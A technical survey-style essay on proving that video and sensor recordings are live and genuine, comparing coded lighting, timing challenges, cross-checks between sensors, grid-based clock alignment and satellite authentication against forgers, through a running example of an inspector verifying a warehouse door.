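The standard setup works for phones up to 3 metres from the speaker and up to 60 degrees to one side. The phone must stay still and have the projected area in the picture. The signal remained readable until the surrounding light reached about 4,000 lux, roughly 20 times typical indoor brightness. In a user study, participants mostly did no better than chance at telling whether the projector was on.

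VeriLight's key must stay secret, even after the speech, because the same key creates and checks the code. Anyone who could verify a video could also forge its signal. Schwartz and colleagues therefore propose a secure online service that checks videos without revealing the key. A public-key signature would let anyone check, but it wouldn't fit into the few hundred bits a second that the light can carry.

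VeriLight's own camera is vulnerable to staging. Schwartz and colleagues describe an attacker who places a screen playing a fake speech in front of it. The system would describe the fake face, authenticate the description and project a valid signal, which the attacker could then add to his video. They suggest using a depth sensor to tell a flat screen from a person, but leave that to future work. A lookalike with a real face would pass the depth test, though the identity check might catch him.

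For the warehouse, VeriLight would have to describe a door instead of a face. Its designers say the framework can use other features, but somebody has to choose them in advance. Anything the description leaves out is unprotected, which in the present version includes clothing and the background.

### Disagreement over copied codes

Schwartz and colleagues criticise noise-coded illumination because its code contains nothing specific about the speech. They argue that a forger can copy the valid signal from a genuine video onto a fake. They also object that a trained analyst has to interpret the code images.

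Michael and colleagues tested several attacks by forgers who know about the coded light. Attempts to estimate and copy the code tended to leave detectable flaws, because the flicker contains an image of the original scene. A careless copy carries over traces of that scene or makes the new content inconsistent with its surroundings. A forger who separates the light accurately and redraws the response for his own scene might still succeed, and the researchers expect new attacks. No outside team appears to have published one so far, but this is weak evidence of security because the method was only introduced in 2025.

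The argument matters less for the warehouse camera, because the owner would have to show the camera the copy on a screen, and the copy would have to contain today's code.

### Colour codes and moiré patterns

A code can vary the light's colour instead of its brightness. In *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras*, Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) mix light from ten kinds of LED into two whites that look alike to people but slightly different to a camera. Switching between them at up to 15 Hz puts 128 bits into a ten-second clip. They want to use the code to detect videos that were not filmed at the claimed place.

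The capacity would be enough for a shortened beacon value or authentication code. But the software reads each bit from the average change across the picture, so it doesn't check whether every object responds correctly to the light. An owner with a screen could probably pass the check by tinting the whole picture slightly in time with the lamp. To catch this, the inspector would need to examine how separate areas respond, as a code image allows.

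In 2026, Qing, Zheng and colleagues, in *Moiré Video Authentication*, did away with the lamp. They place two fine line patterns about a millimetre apart on a badge that a speaker can wear. The overlapping lines form broad stripes, a *moiré pattern*, which shift when the badge moves sideways relative to the camera. If the badge moves by $\Delta u$ in the picture, the stripes shift in phase by

$$\Delta\phi = \pm\frac{2\pi g}{p\,f}\,\Delta u$$

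where $g$ is the gap between the layers, $p$ is the spacing of the rear lines and $f$ is the camera's focal length. The camera's distance cancels out. The verifier doesn't need to know the other constants either, because they stay fixed during a recording and she only has to check that the two movements are proportional. She does have to subtract any rotation of the camera, which moves the badge in the picture without shifting its stripes.

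Qing and colleagues filmed 87 clips of 12 people with an iPhone and found that real and AI-generated videos gave significantly different correlations. They argue that current video generators don't calculate the optics. But ordinary 3D graphics software can. The researchers used Blender to render accurate moiré patterns for a controlled test, and a forger could do the same.

The badge also contains nothing unpredictable, so it can't date a recording. If the warehouse camera stays still and the owner plays it a genuine film of someone wearing the badge on a screen, the stripes and the badge will still move in proportion. The inspector could detect the screen by sliding the camera sideways, because the filmed badge would shift in the picture but its stripes wouldn't respond to the movement.

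## Judging a reply to a challenge by its speed

A steel door reflects the inspector's lamp the moment the light arrives. If the warehouse owner fakes the reflection on a screen, he has to detect the flash, compute a new picture and display it. His reply is late by

$$D = d_{\text{sense}} + d_{\text{compute}} + d_{\text{display}}$$

If the inspector sets a deadline that a real reflection can meet but the owner's equipment is too slow for, she can reject his reply for being late, however convincing it looks.

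A light detector can react within microseconds, so sensing a simple flash takes the owner almost no time. Displaying the result is harder to speed up. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second can only start a new picture every 16.7 milliseconds (ms), so after a flash at a random moment, the next picture starts 8.3 ms later on average. At 240 refreshes a second the average delay is 2.1 ms, and at 1,000 it would be 0.5 ms.

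The inspector must also be able to measure such small delays. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures one every 33 ms, so a reply that is 5 ms late will usually appear in the same frame as one that is on time.

### Face Flashing

*Face Flashing* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a face login method that can detect delays much shorter than one frame. The user holds a phone about 20 cm away while the screen flashes random coloured images and the front camera films the light reflected from the face.

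Some images are a single colour, and others add a horizontal belt of a second colour, a quarter of the screen high. The screen draws each image line by line from the top, so the phone can calculate when the belt lights up. The camera has a rolling shutter, so only the lines it is reading at that moment should contain the belt's light.

For example, a 60 Hz screen takes 16.7 ms to draw an image, so a belt that starts halfway down appears after 8.3 ms. If the camera began a 16.7 ms scan when the screen began drawing, the belt's light should first appear halfway across the camera's picture.

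The software compares that strip with the same strip under a plain colour and estimates where on the screen the belt was. A late reply puts the wrong light into the strip, which causes an error in the estimate. The software multiplies the average error over many flashes by the spread of the errors, and rejects the user if the result is too large. An attacker could try to cancel his average delay by guessing ahead, but his errors would still vary from flash to flash because his screen doesn't refresh in step with the phone's.

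The screen takes 1/240 of a second to draw the belt, and the estimates become clearly wrong once a reply is late by half that time. Tang and colleagues therefore set the longest acceptable delay at 1/480 of a second, about 2.1 ms. The average wait for the next refresh on a 240 Hz screen is already that long.

A second check tests the shape of the face. The software divides each pixel by a reference pixel on the same face, which cancels the colour and strength of the light and leaves a pattern that depends on skin and shape. A neural network then classifies the pattern as coming from a face or from something flat.

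The team recorded 2,274 videos of 174 people and made fakes by filming the videos as they replayed on four screens. In the final test, the shape check wrongly rejected 75 of 3,000 genuine frames and accepted none of 3,000 fake ones. The genuine frames came from only 300 videos, so they aren't 3,000 independent trials. Accuracy was 99.8% for people standing still in steady light, 97.3% for people walking outside at night, and 60% under the most violent shaking.

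The researchers switched off the timing check for the test with the four screens, so those error rates don't show how well the deadline works. To test the deadline, they compared a mirror with a laptop that displayed whatever its own camera was filming. The laptop was clearly slower, but they report this only as a graph, and such a laptop is about the slowest attack one could choose.

They concede that a silicone mask might pass, and so might an attacker with extremely fast equipment, such as a 100,000 Hz screen and a camera that takes 675,000 pictures a second. Under their own limit of 2.1 ms, though, much slower equipment might be enough, since a 1,000 Hz screen would leave an attacker about 1.6 ms on average for everything else. Narrower belts would tighten the limit but would weaken the signal.

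### Using the same idea at the warehouse

The inspector could project moving belts onto the door and look for them in the rows that the camera was reading at the time. Face Flashing has an advantage because one phone controls both the screen and the camera. At the warehouse, the projector and the camera need clocks that agree to within a fraction of a millisecond, because a 5 ms disagreement would make a 2 ms limit meaningless.

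A false door on a screen might also betray itself without accurate clocks, because the screen's surface reflects the real lamp at once while the picture on it responds a little later. With $c(t)$ as the lamp's code, a point on the screen would have the brightness

$$I(t) = A + R\,c(t) + L\,c(t-\tau)$$

where $A$ is the steady light, $R$ is the reflection from the glass, $L$ is the imitated response and $\tau$ is the owner's delay. When the inspector compares the recording with shifted copies of the code, a real door should match at one shift and the screen at two. The slow code of noise-coded illumination is unsuitable for this, because the two responses would blur into one. The owner could also shade his screen from the lamp, and then the inspector needs the clocks after all.

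### Why human reactions make a poor deadline

Many login systems ask the user to blink, turn their head or read out numbers. Tang and colleagues object that people respond slowly and at varying speeds, so a computer can produce a false response sooner than a real person would. Light reflects without a human reaction time, so a forger can't use that delay to produce a fake.

Kably (2026), in *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification*, proposes to time the eyes anyway. The user follows a dot that moves unpredictably and changes in brightness. The gaze should follow after about 150 ms and the pupil should narrow after about 290 ms. Kably tested the idea only in simulation, with 10,000 trials for each kind of attack. The results show how strongly such a test depends on the forger's rendering delay:

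| Rendering delay | AUC, one round | AUC, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 ms | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 25 ms | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 50 ms | 0.95 | 1.00 |

As before, an AUC of 0.5 means guessing. Repeating the test averages out the variation in people's reactions, which makes a small delay easier to detect. If there is no delay, repetition can't help. Kably also assumes that the forger's delay varies independently from round to round, and warns that the gains may be smaller if it doesn't.

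Even these figures are probably too favourable, because the simulation adds the rendering delay to a normal human reaction time. This models an impostor whose own eyes control a false face. A program that calculates the eye movements directly from the dot's path has no human reaction delay, so it has 150 ms to draw the moving eye and can delay its output if it finishes early.

### Changing the light on a video call

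In a video call, the caller's screen lights their face. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, change that light in a controlled way and measure whether the caller's face changes as expected. A program that replaces the caller's face also has to reproduce the changing light on the fake one.

*Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) uses a smaller target, the cornea. One participant briefly displays a distinctive pattern on the shared screen, and the software checks for its reflection in the other person's eyes. Real-time deepfakes at the time failed to reproduce this reflection.

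Neither test needs special equipment, but a deadline on an ordinary call has to be loose because the challenge and the compressed video sent back both cross the internet with varying delays. A verifier who allows for that variation also gives a forger time to adjust the face. These tests therefore depend more on how accurately a program can relight a face, or draw a reflection in an eye, than on how quickly it responds. A caller who shows their real face but lies about their identity would pass both tests.

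### Random codes in front of a security camera

In *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras* (2015), Valente and Cárdenas proposed a way to detect when an intruder has taken over a surveillance camera and is sending old footage. They placed a display in the camera's view and showed a new random string on it every 3 seconds, as plain text or a QR code. A separate computer, the only part of the system that has to be trustworthy, reads the string from the incoming video and compares it with the one it sent. The camera needs no changes, so the method also works with old equipment.

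A simple flashing light was rejected because an intruder could save one picture with the light on and one with it off, then send whichever was needed. A long random string practically never repeats, so a saved picture would be of little use.

In tests with 100 codes of each length, the software read 97% to 100% of QR codes containing up to 200 characters, and 90% to 94% of longer ones. A QR code with the wrong content triggers an alarm immediately. An unreadable code might only be blurred, so the system tolerates three in a row. An intruder who knows this can make the code unreadable and gain about 9 seconds, then send genuine video until the count of unreadable codes returns to zero and repeat the attack. New codes every second and a stricter alarm would reduce the gain to 2 seconds.

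Plain text turned out to be safer, although the software reads it less accurately. It got about 89% to 93% of the characters right, which allows a graded score. If $\varepsilon_k$ is the percentage of wrong characters in the $k$th string, the running score is

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + \varepsilon_k - 8)$$

and the alarm sounds above 15. A string with 7% of its characters wrong leaves the score at 0. A string from old footage has more than 85% wrong, so a single one raises the score to at least 77. The intruder could not send even one old string undetected.

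A cleverer intruder could cut the current code out of the live picture and paste it onto old footage. Valente and Cárdenas partly counter this with a forensic tool that finds areas with a different compression history. In the one example they show, the pasted code stands out. They add that an intruder would struggle to disguise the paste before the next check because doing so took a lot of computing, which was a reasonable expectation in 2015 but not one they tested. Their later article, *Improving the Security of Visual Challenges*, considers intruders who can capture and recreate the correct challenge, and adds infrared LEDs and coloured bulbs as possible signals.

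At the warehouse, a deadline on the code would achieve very little, because it only tests the parts of the picture that the challenge changes. As with the numbered card, the owner can leave the real display in view and put his screen behind it.

### Sensors that fall silent

Active sensors, such as radar, ultrasonic rangefinders and some wheel-speed sensors in cars, send out a signal and measure what comes back. An attacker can deceive them by transmitting a false echo. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes a defence called PyCRA, which they first published in 2015. The sensor switches off its own signal at random moments. Any genuine echo then stops, so anything the sensor still receives must come from somebody else.

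In symbols, the sensor transmits

$$B(t) = u(t)\,A(t)$$

where $A(t)$ is its normal signal and $u(t)$ switches unpredictably between 1 and 0. An attacker who notices the silence can turn his transmitter off, but no physical device stops instantly. In the researchers' worked example, his signal takes 2 ms to fade.

The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, about 15 times as long as the attacker's in that example. PyCRA therefore uses a mathematical model of the sensor to predict the normal fading and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. If the average square of what remains exceeds a limit set by the ordinary noise, the system reports an attack. To test this, the team built a magnetic wheel-speed sensor with a toothed ring from a Mazda and used a second coil as the attacker.

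The attacker must also judge when the silence has ended. Resuming too early exposes him, while resuming too late lets the sensor take true readings in the meantime. If he has a 1% chance of resuming too early each time, he has about a 63% chance of exposing himself at least once in 100 silences. PyCRA makes the end of the silence harder to detect by bringing the signal back at reduced strength, in a step called the *confusion phase*. At a third of its normal strength, the signal takes him nine times as long to detect with the same confidence.

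In *Sampling Race* (2016), Shin, Son and colleagues objected that attackers can evade such timing checks because the sensor samples the physical signal only at intervals. They concluded that no robust general defence yet existed. Shoukry and colleagues had proposed the confusion phase a few months earlier, so it wasn't a reply to this objection.

PyCRA also assumes that the object being measured is genuine. A replica door returns a perfectly good echo and falls silent on time.

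An ordinary camera emits no signal to switch off, but the inspector can switch off her lamp instead. In a windowless warehouse with every other light off, the picture should go dark as soon as the lamp does. A screen in front of the lens would keep glowing until the owner's equipment reacted.

### How much slow rendering is still worth

Bennett's time brackets originally relied on the difficulty of computing a convincing false scene within seconds. For faces, this difficulty was already doubtful by 2016, when Face2Face, a system cited in *Protecting Real-time Video Chat against Fake Facial Videos Generated by Face Reenactment* (Shang and Wu, 2020), altered people's facial expressions in video as it played.

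The number of pictures a program produces per second doesn't show whether it can meet a deadline. A car factory may finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day to build. Similarly, a program can deliver 30 pictures a second with every picture 200 ms late. The video would look smooth, but a flash in the room would show up on the false face 200 ms after it should.

The delay that matters is therefore the time from a change in the challenge to the matching change on the screen. Kably tried a range of values in the simulation instead of measuring real programs, and lists tests against them as future work. An inspector would be unwise to rely on any particular delay, especially as a forger can shorten it by buying faster hardware or settling for a simpler picture.

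For a motionless door, the verifier should assume that computing a reply takes almost no time. A high-definition colour picture contains about 6.2 million values, so combining the 21 stored pictures that cover 20 projected squares takes roughly 260 million simple operations. A graphics chip that performs a trillion operations a second could in principle do this in about 0.3 ms.

The remaining protection depends on the scene and the challenge. When a guard walks through projected light, the stored pictures no longer fit, and the owner's program has to work out how each new pattern falls on a moving body. The owner also needs a camera to read the whole pattern, whereas a single detector is enough for a lamp that only brightens and dims. The display adds its delay regardless of the program. A few seconds' head start, as in the beacon example, gives a forger plenty of time for all these steps,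 but a limit of 2 ms still rules out ordinary cameras and screens.

### From time to distance

A relay skips the computing altogether, because the owner shows live video of a real door elsewhere. Since nothing can travel faster than light, a quick enough reply would prove that the scene is nearby. If the reply arrives after a time $t$, the responding object can be no farther away than

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

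where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second.

At 30 frames per second, each video frame lasts 33 ms, long enough for light to travel to a point 5,000 km away and back. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, but they can still make the round trip to a point more than 3,000 km away. An inspector in London who knows only that the reply arrived within one frame therefore can't rule out that the door is in Cairo.

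| Time limit | Greatest possible distance | What should miss the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 3 million km | older recordings |
| 33 ms | 5,000 km | slow rendering |
| 2.1 ms | 310 km | ordinary cameras and screens |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | a reply from across town |

A relay from a building 10 km away adds only about 0.07 ms of light travel time, which a video camera is very unlikely to detect. The owner's equipment adds far more delay, because the second camera has to take a picture, the link has to carry it, and the screen has to wait for its next refresh. A check like Face Flashing's could therefore catch many relays, but only because the equipment is slow. Better equipment would shrink that delay, and the inspector would still not know where the door was.

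*Distance bounding* times a signal's round trip to limit how far away a device can be. The verifier sends a random bit to the device, which immediately returns a bit that depends on the one it received and on a secret key. A distant device can't reply early enough to seem closer without guessing. If it has an even chance of guessing each bit correctly, its chance of getting 20 in a row is about one in a million. The verifier has to time the exchange very precisely, and the device has to answer almost instantly, because every microsecond of allowance adds 150 m to the possible distance. A camera that needs milliseconds to take a picture is too slow for this exchange.

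### Genuine replies from somewhere else

Without such precise timing, strong cryptography doesn't stop a relay. *MoSign* (Che, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for people with anonymous avatars in virtual reality to prove who they are to someone they trust. The avatar's movements carry a hidden code, which the software computes from a secret key, a nonce that the verifier issues for each session, and a counter that advances every 10 seconds.

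When the researchers replayed recordings in a new session with a fresh nonce, the verifier rejected all 512. But a recording replayed one counter step late in the same session passed in all 256 trials, because the verifier has to allow for clocks that are out of sync. The verifier can accept a relayed reply as genuine when it is up to 20 seconds old.

Shortening that allowance would help only to a limited extent. The software needs a whole stretch of movement before it can add the code, so it holds back 9.8 seconds of motion before sending any. A version with shorter stretches holds back 2 seconds, which is still about a thousand times Face Flashing's limit.

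Che and colleagues exclude real-time relay from their claims, "as for any challenge-response". That is too sweeping, since distance bounding is a form of challenge and response, and they name it elsewhere as the standard remedy. The limitation does apply to schemes that allow seconds for a reply. Kably concedes that the eye test has a similar weakness. If a real person elsewhere watches the dot and the attacker relays live video of their eyes, the timing can look right. Kably's remedy is to check the iris pattern as well, to confirm that the eye belongs to the right person.

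The inspector could bolt a distance-bounding device to the warehouse door and time its replies from a few metres away. If the device replies within a microsecond, it is no more than 150 m from her equipment. But the owner can leave the device on the real door and put his screen in front of the camera. The device will still reply correctly and on time while the camera films the screen's image of a door in another building.

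## Checking one sensor against others that fail independently

The warehouse owner can get past the distance-bounding device because it doesn't measure anything that the camera also records. A vibration sensor bolted to the same door would be harder to get past. If he opened the real door behind his screen, the sensor would record a jolt while the camera recorded a door that never moved.

Most events leave related traces in several sensors at once. An opening door shakes, makes a noise and changes how radio waves bounce around the room. To hide that the door opened, the owner has to falsify all these traces and make them consistent with each other.

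Software can compare two sensors by checking whether they agree on something both can measure, such as the moment a movement began. The inspector doesn't have to send a challenge, so this also works while nobody is watching. But if the readings disagree, she can't tell from that alone which sensor to disbelieve.

### Depth against the picture

A screen showing a street is flat, even though the street in the picture appears to have depth. Some phones can detect this flatness with a *time-of-flight sensor*, which sends out light to measure how far away each part of the scene is. However, rejecting every flat scene would also reject genuine recordings of walls and floors.

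Scoop, the system by Liu and colleagues, makes two depth maps. One comes from the time-of-flight sensor, and the other comes from a neural network that uses only the picture to estimate how far away things appear to be. Where the maps differ, Scoop marks that part of the picture as misleading.

The researchers tested it on 78 recaptured scenes and 44 ordinary ones. It was about 95% accurate on an iPhone 14 Pro but only 74% accurate on a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, where the false-alarm rate was 18%. They report a false-alarm rate of 0.02% on the iPhone, but one false alarm in 44 scenes would be 2.3%, so the figure may be a misprint for 2%.

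People do much worse. In the same study, 43 participants looked at eight original photos and eight photos of a television screen. They knew some were recaptures but got only 50% right, the same as guessing.

Scoop fails if the false object has the right shape, as a 3D-printed model would. It also can't distinguish a real wall from a picture of a wall, since both depth maps are flat. A shut steel door poses the same problem, but the inspector knows how far the camera is from the door. If the door is 6 metres away and the sensor measures 1 metre, something is in between. To pass this check, the owner would have to place a life-size screen or print where the door should be. The phones' sensors reached only about 8 metres, which also limits the method.

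Sony's check for flat displays uses depth information from the same sensor as the picture, along the same line of sight, so the owner can't block the camera's view of the door while leaving the depth sensor's view clear. The check now covers MP4 video as well as still images on most supported models, so one signed clip could contain both depth information and a changing light code. News organisations must run the check on Sony's paid website, and Sony's description includes no error rates.

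### A moving phone against a moving picture

When someone films with a handheld phone, the picture shifts as the phone moves, and the phone's *accelerometer*, which measures changes in its motion, registers the same movement. *Seeing is Not Believing*, by Rahman, Topkara and Carbunar, describes Movee, an app that checks whether the two agree. Before filming, the user has to turn the phone towards a target that appears at a random edge of the screen. Movee then compares the picture with the accelerometer readings for six seconds. Its equal error rate was 8%, which means that at the setting where the two error rates were equal, it accepted 8% of fakes and rejected 8% of genuine videos.

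Movee stops checking after those six seconds. In *Video Liveness for Citizen Journalism*, Rahman, Azimpourkivi and colleagues (2017) pointed out that an attacker can pass the check and then film anything. Their successor system, Vamos, checks the whole video in six-second pieces and lets the user move freely. It works out how far the picture shifts from frame to frame, removes gravity from the accelerometer readings, and measures how much it has to stretch or squeeze one series of measurements to fit the other. A program trained on genuine and false examples then makes the decision.

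The team tested Vamos on 160 videos from 16 people, combined with false motion data. An exact copy of the picture's motion was easy to catch, because real sensors never agree perfectly. The accelerometer, for instance, keeps registering movement briefly after the phone stops. Two people fooled Vamos far more often by watching a video and re-enacting its movements by hand. Vamos accepted 35% of the false six-second pieces when its training examples included such re-enactments, and 77% when they didn't.

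Rahman and colleagues report that Vamos was 93% accurate on longer videos that contained re-enacted pieces, missing 16% of the fakes and wrongly rejecting 4% of the genuine videos. But with three fakes for every genuine video, those error rates give an accuracy of 87%. Swapping the two rates gives 93%, so one of the published figures is probably mislabelled.

In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method. Their software ignores the picture and checks only whether the phone moves as it normally does when a person takes a selfie for an identity check. They trained it on 375 genuine recordings from 30 people and tested it on 35 imitations of attacks. The version that accepted the fewest imitations let through 32% of them and rejected 2.4% of the genuine recordings. It caught all six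 cases in which the phone lay on a table or in a mount, but a person who holds a phone up to a screen moves it much as a person taking a genuine selfie would.

The warehouse camera is fixed to a wall, so the inspector would have to ask a guard to film the door with a phone. If the phone signs its motion data together with the video, the owner can't attach false data afterwards, as the attackers in the Vamos tests did. But he may not need to if the guard is his accomplice. Nothing moves in footage of a shut door, so if the guard films that footage from a screen, all the movement in the new video comes from the guard's hand. That movement will match the accelerometer data, except perhaps in scale, because the screen is closer than the door would be.

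### Wi-Fi against people on camera

A receiver can measure how a Wi-Fi signal has changed on its way from the transmitter. These measurements, called *channel state information*, fluctuate when somebody moves nearby because human bodies reflect Wi-Fi signals. If they show a person walking around while the video shows an empty room, something is wrong with either the measurements or the video.

*SurFi* (Lakshmanan, Bang and colleagues, 2019) compares three features of each movement: when it starts, when it ends and how fast it repeats. The video gets one point if the starting times are within 2.5 seconds of each other, one if the ending times are within 2 seconds, and one if the rates are within 0.25 Hz. The system averages the points over several movements and raises an alarm if the average is too low.

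In a test, four people waved an arm, thumped a table and clapped in an office of about 13 square metres. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the system detected 36% of replayed videos after one movement and 98.8% after five. The movements were regular and deliberately different from one another, but a thief's might not be, and he might leave before making five.

*Forgery Attack Detection in Surveillance Video Streams Using Wi-Fi Channel State Information* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes Secure-Pose, a system that uses a neural network to estimate the positions of people's joints from Wi-Fi readings, then compares them with the bodies in the video. It can therefore also detect when somebody has erased one person from a picture of several. In two offices and a corridor, with up to four people present, it caught 99.2% of forged segments and wrongly flagged 1.8% of genuine ones.

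Each segment lasts 1.6 seconds, so a 1.8% false alarm rate would mean about 40 false alarms an hour. A working system would have to wait for several suspicious segments in a row before raising an alarm. Huang and colleagues trained and tested Secure-Pose on recordings from the same rooms, so its accuracy in an unfamiliar building is unknown.

Both teams assume that nobody tampers with the Wi-Fi readings. That is reasonable if an intruder has broken into only the camera. But the warehouse owner may also control the Wi-Fi equipment, so the inspector should install her own receiver and have it sign its readings. Even then, the comparison works only if somebody moves. If the owner plays footage of the shut door while the warehouse is empty, the footage will match the Wi-Fi readings.

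### Several cameras on one grid

Nagothu and colleagues built a surveillance system that compares a camera's hum with the supply at a wall socket. The same comparison should work between cameras on one grid, since they all record the same drift if their traces are usable.

If the feeds from two cameras do not match, the inspector cannot tell from the mismatch alone which one is old footage. Four cameras allow six pairwise comparisons. If only one feed is a replay, the three comparisons that involve it fail and the other three succeed, so the inspector can identify it.

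If the owner replays all four feeds from the same earlier evening, all six comparisons succeed. The inspector then needs a grid log that the owner doesn't control. As with a single camera, today's hum can also enter through the power cable while the camera films only a screen.

### Aligning the clocks

These comparisons only make sense if the sensors' clocks agree. Suppose the door opens for three seconds and the vibration sensor's clock is five seconds ahead of the camera's. The jolt will seem to happen while the camera shows the door shut, and a genuine recording will look false. The inspector could allow for a five-second difference, but a forger could exploit that allowance too.

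Computers usually set their clocks by requesting the time from a server over a network. The device calculates the time as if the request and the reply took equally long to travel. If an attacker delays one of them by two seconds, the device's clock will be wrong by one second. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker delays the message without changing it.

Viswanathan, Tan and Yau (2018), in *Exploiting Electrical Grid for Accurate and Secure Clock Synchronization*, use the grid to avoid this weakness. On a 50 Hz grid, each cycle of the voltage lasts about 20 milliseconds, but the exact length varies by a few microseconds. Their devices plug into the mains and record the length of every cycle. Two of them can then align their clocks as follows:

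1. Device A records a series of cycle lengths, which the researchers call a *time fingerprint*.
2. It signs the fingerprint together with its own clock reading and sends both to device B.
3. Device B looks for the same fingerprint in its own record and notes what its clock showed at that point.
4. The difference between the two readings is the difference between the clocks.

If A's clock showed 14:00:00.0 and B's showed 14:00:03.2, B's clock is 3.2 seconds ahead. It doesn't matter whether the message took a millisecond or an hour to arrive.

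The average error was 0.1 milliseconds between two buildings in Singapore 10 km apart. It was 10 microseconds on one floor of an office building, which would be accurate enough for the projector and camera in a test with a 2-millisecond deadline. Heavy machinery near only one of the devices made the error much larger, though it stayed below a second. Noise occasionally makes a fingerprint match in the wrong place. The researchers can correct one such mistake by comparing four devices with one another, which gives six pairs.

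The method makes the clocks agree, but both can still show the wrong time. To correct that, one of the devices needs a trusted source of time, or the inspector can match the fingerprint against one recorded by a device outside the warehouse. Falsifying a whole grid's voltage would be far too expensive for an attacker, as Viswanathan and colleagues argue, but the owner only has to control the supply to his own sockets, which he could do with a generator or a power converter.

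### Satellite time and position

A satellite navigation receiver can check both time and place, which it calculates from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. But ordinary civilian signals carry no proof of origin, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. Viswanathan and colleagues cite one demonstration of this from 1.4 km away and another with equipment that cost about 300 US dollars.

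Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has added a safeguard called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite sends its data with a short authentication code and reveals the key to that code about 30 seconds later. The receiver keeps the data until the key arrives, then checks that the code is correct and that the key belongs to a series it can trace back to Galileo. A forger can't compute a valid code before the key is public. The receiver also needs its own roughly correct clock, because otherwise it might accept a code forged after the key was released.

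OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal, but the receiver calculates its position from the signal's arrival time. An attacker can pick up genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly later without changing the data, and every code will still be valid. If he delays all the signals equally, the receiver reports the position of the attacker's receiving antenna and a time slightly behind the true time. If he delays some more than others, the reported position changes too, since each microsecond of delay adds 300 metres to a satellite's apparent distance. A receiver with an accurate independent clock can detect a long delay, but not one smaller than the clock's own error.

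In the warehouse example, satellite navigation could reveal that the owner had taken the camera to a replica in another town, unless he rebroadcast signals from the real site. It can't detect a screen placed in front of a camera that never moved. Indoors, the signals may also be too weak to use without an antenna on the roof, where the owner could tamper with it.

### When one act defeats every check

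Suppose the inspector uses three checks, and a deception has a 10% chance of getting past each one. If the checks fail independently, the chance of getting past all three is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the owner finds a single trick that defeats all of them at once. If $c$ is the chance of such a trick, $p$ the chance of getting past each check without it, and $n$ the number of checks, the chance that the deception succeeds is

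$$c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

With these values, that is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001$, about 5.1%, or 51 times the figure for independent checks. Adding sensors hardly reduces it:

| Checks | Fully independent | 5% chance of a common trick | 1% chance of a common trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Once there are three checks, the inspector gains far more by removing a shared weakness than by adding three more sensors. These percentages are only an illustration, and the real value of $c$ is hard to measure. Published error rates don't provide it, because each team tests its own system against attacks it chose. The owner will look for an attack that is new to the system, and an attack of that kind more than doubled the share of fakes that got past Vamos.

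At the warehouse, the sensors' most obvious shared weakness is the owner. He has the keys, employs the guards and can work on the equipment at night. If all the sensors run off his power supply, he can switch them off together and blame a power cut. If they all send their data through his network, he can delay or block every message, including the ones that set the clocks.

Sensors that share hardware can also fail together. Sony's single light path makes it hard to falsify the depth measurement separately from the picture. But a fault like Nikon's, which made a camera sign pixels it had never captured, might affect both.

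Sensors can also fail together because the owner can influence their surroundings. If two microphones are judged to be in the same room because they pick up the same background noise, he can make them seem to be together, even in separate buildings, by playing the same loud recording beside each. Wi-Fi readings can respond to people outside the room. When Lakshmanan and colleagues put their receiver 0.9 metres from a corridor, people passing by often triggered it, but at 3.6 metres they no longer did. An owner who knew this could have somebody walk past at the right moment, or cause so many false alarms that the inspector stopped paying attention.

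A replica door is the most serious case. The depth sensor measures a real surface at the right distance, and a person who walks up to the door reflects Wi-Fi exactly as the video suggests. Using sensors that fail independently doesn't help here, because none of them has failed.

### Sensors that belong to rivals

The inspector can reduce the owner's influence by using sensors that belong to people with different interests. The buyer of the disputed goods might install a camera, the insurer a vibration sensor, and a neighbouring business a Wi-Fi receiver on its side of the wall. Each would have its own battery, mobile connection and signing key. The owner would have to deceive or bribe all three parties, and the buyer has a strong reason to refuse a bribe.

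The parties should publish hashes of their data before any of them sees the others' recordings. Otherwise the owner could wait for the buyer's video and then adjust his own to match it. The clocks also need protection, since whoever sets everybody's clock can make readings from untampered sensors disagree.

Rivals may also lie to harm each other. A buyer who wants to get out of the contract could shake his own sensor and claim that the door had moved. If the inspector accepts the door as shut only when all the parties' sensors agree, any one party can block that finding. If she accepts agreement between two of three, two parties who work together can deceive her. Disagreement between the sensors therefore gives her a reason to investigate, perhaps by visiting unannounced with her own instruments, but doesn't prove that the owner cheated.

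## Challenges that test the object itself

A replica door passes the camera, coded lamp and depth sensor checks because it behaves exactly like a door. To detect it, the inspector needs a challenge whose correct response depends on something the owner can't rebuild, such as the random arrangement of glass beads in a block of silicone. An object like this block is called a *physical unclonable function* (PUF). Its responses depend on tiny accidents of manufacture, so even its maker can't produce another that responds the same way.

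The inspector measures some of the object's responses to challenges beforehand and keeps them secret. Later, she repeats those challenges from a distance. If the responses match, the object is probably still there and unchanged.

### Virtual proofs of reality

*Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado et al., 2015) defines a *virtual proof* as a way for a prover to convince a distant verifier of a statement about the physical world by exchanging only digital messages. The statement might be that an object has a certain temperature, that two objects are a certain distance apart, or that somebody has destroyed an object. With high probability, the verifier should be convinced by a true statement and notice a false one. Rührmair (2014) had proposed the idea in *Virtual Proofs of Reality*.

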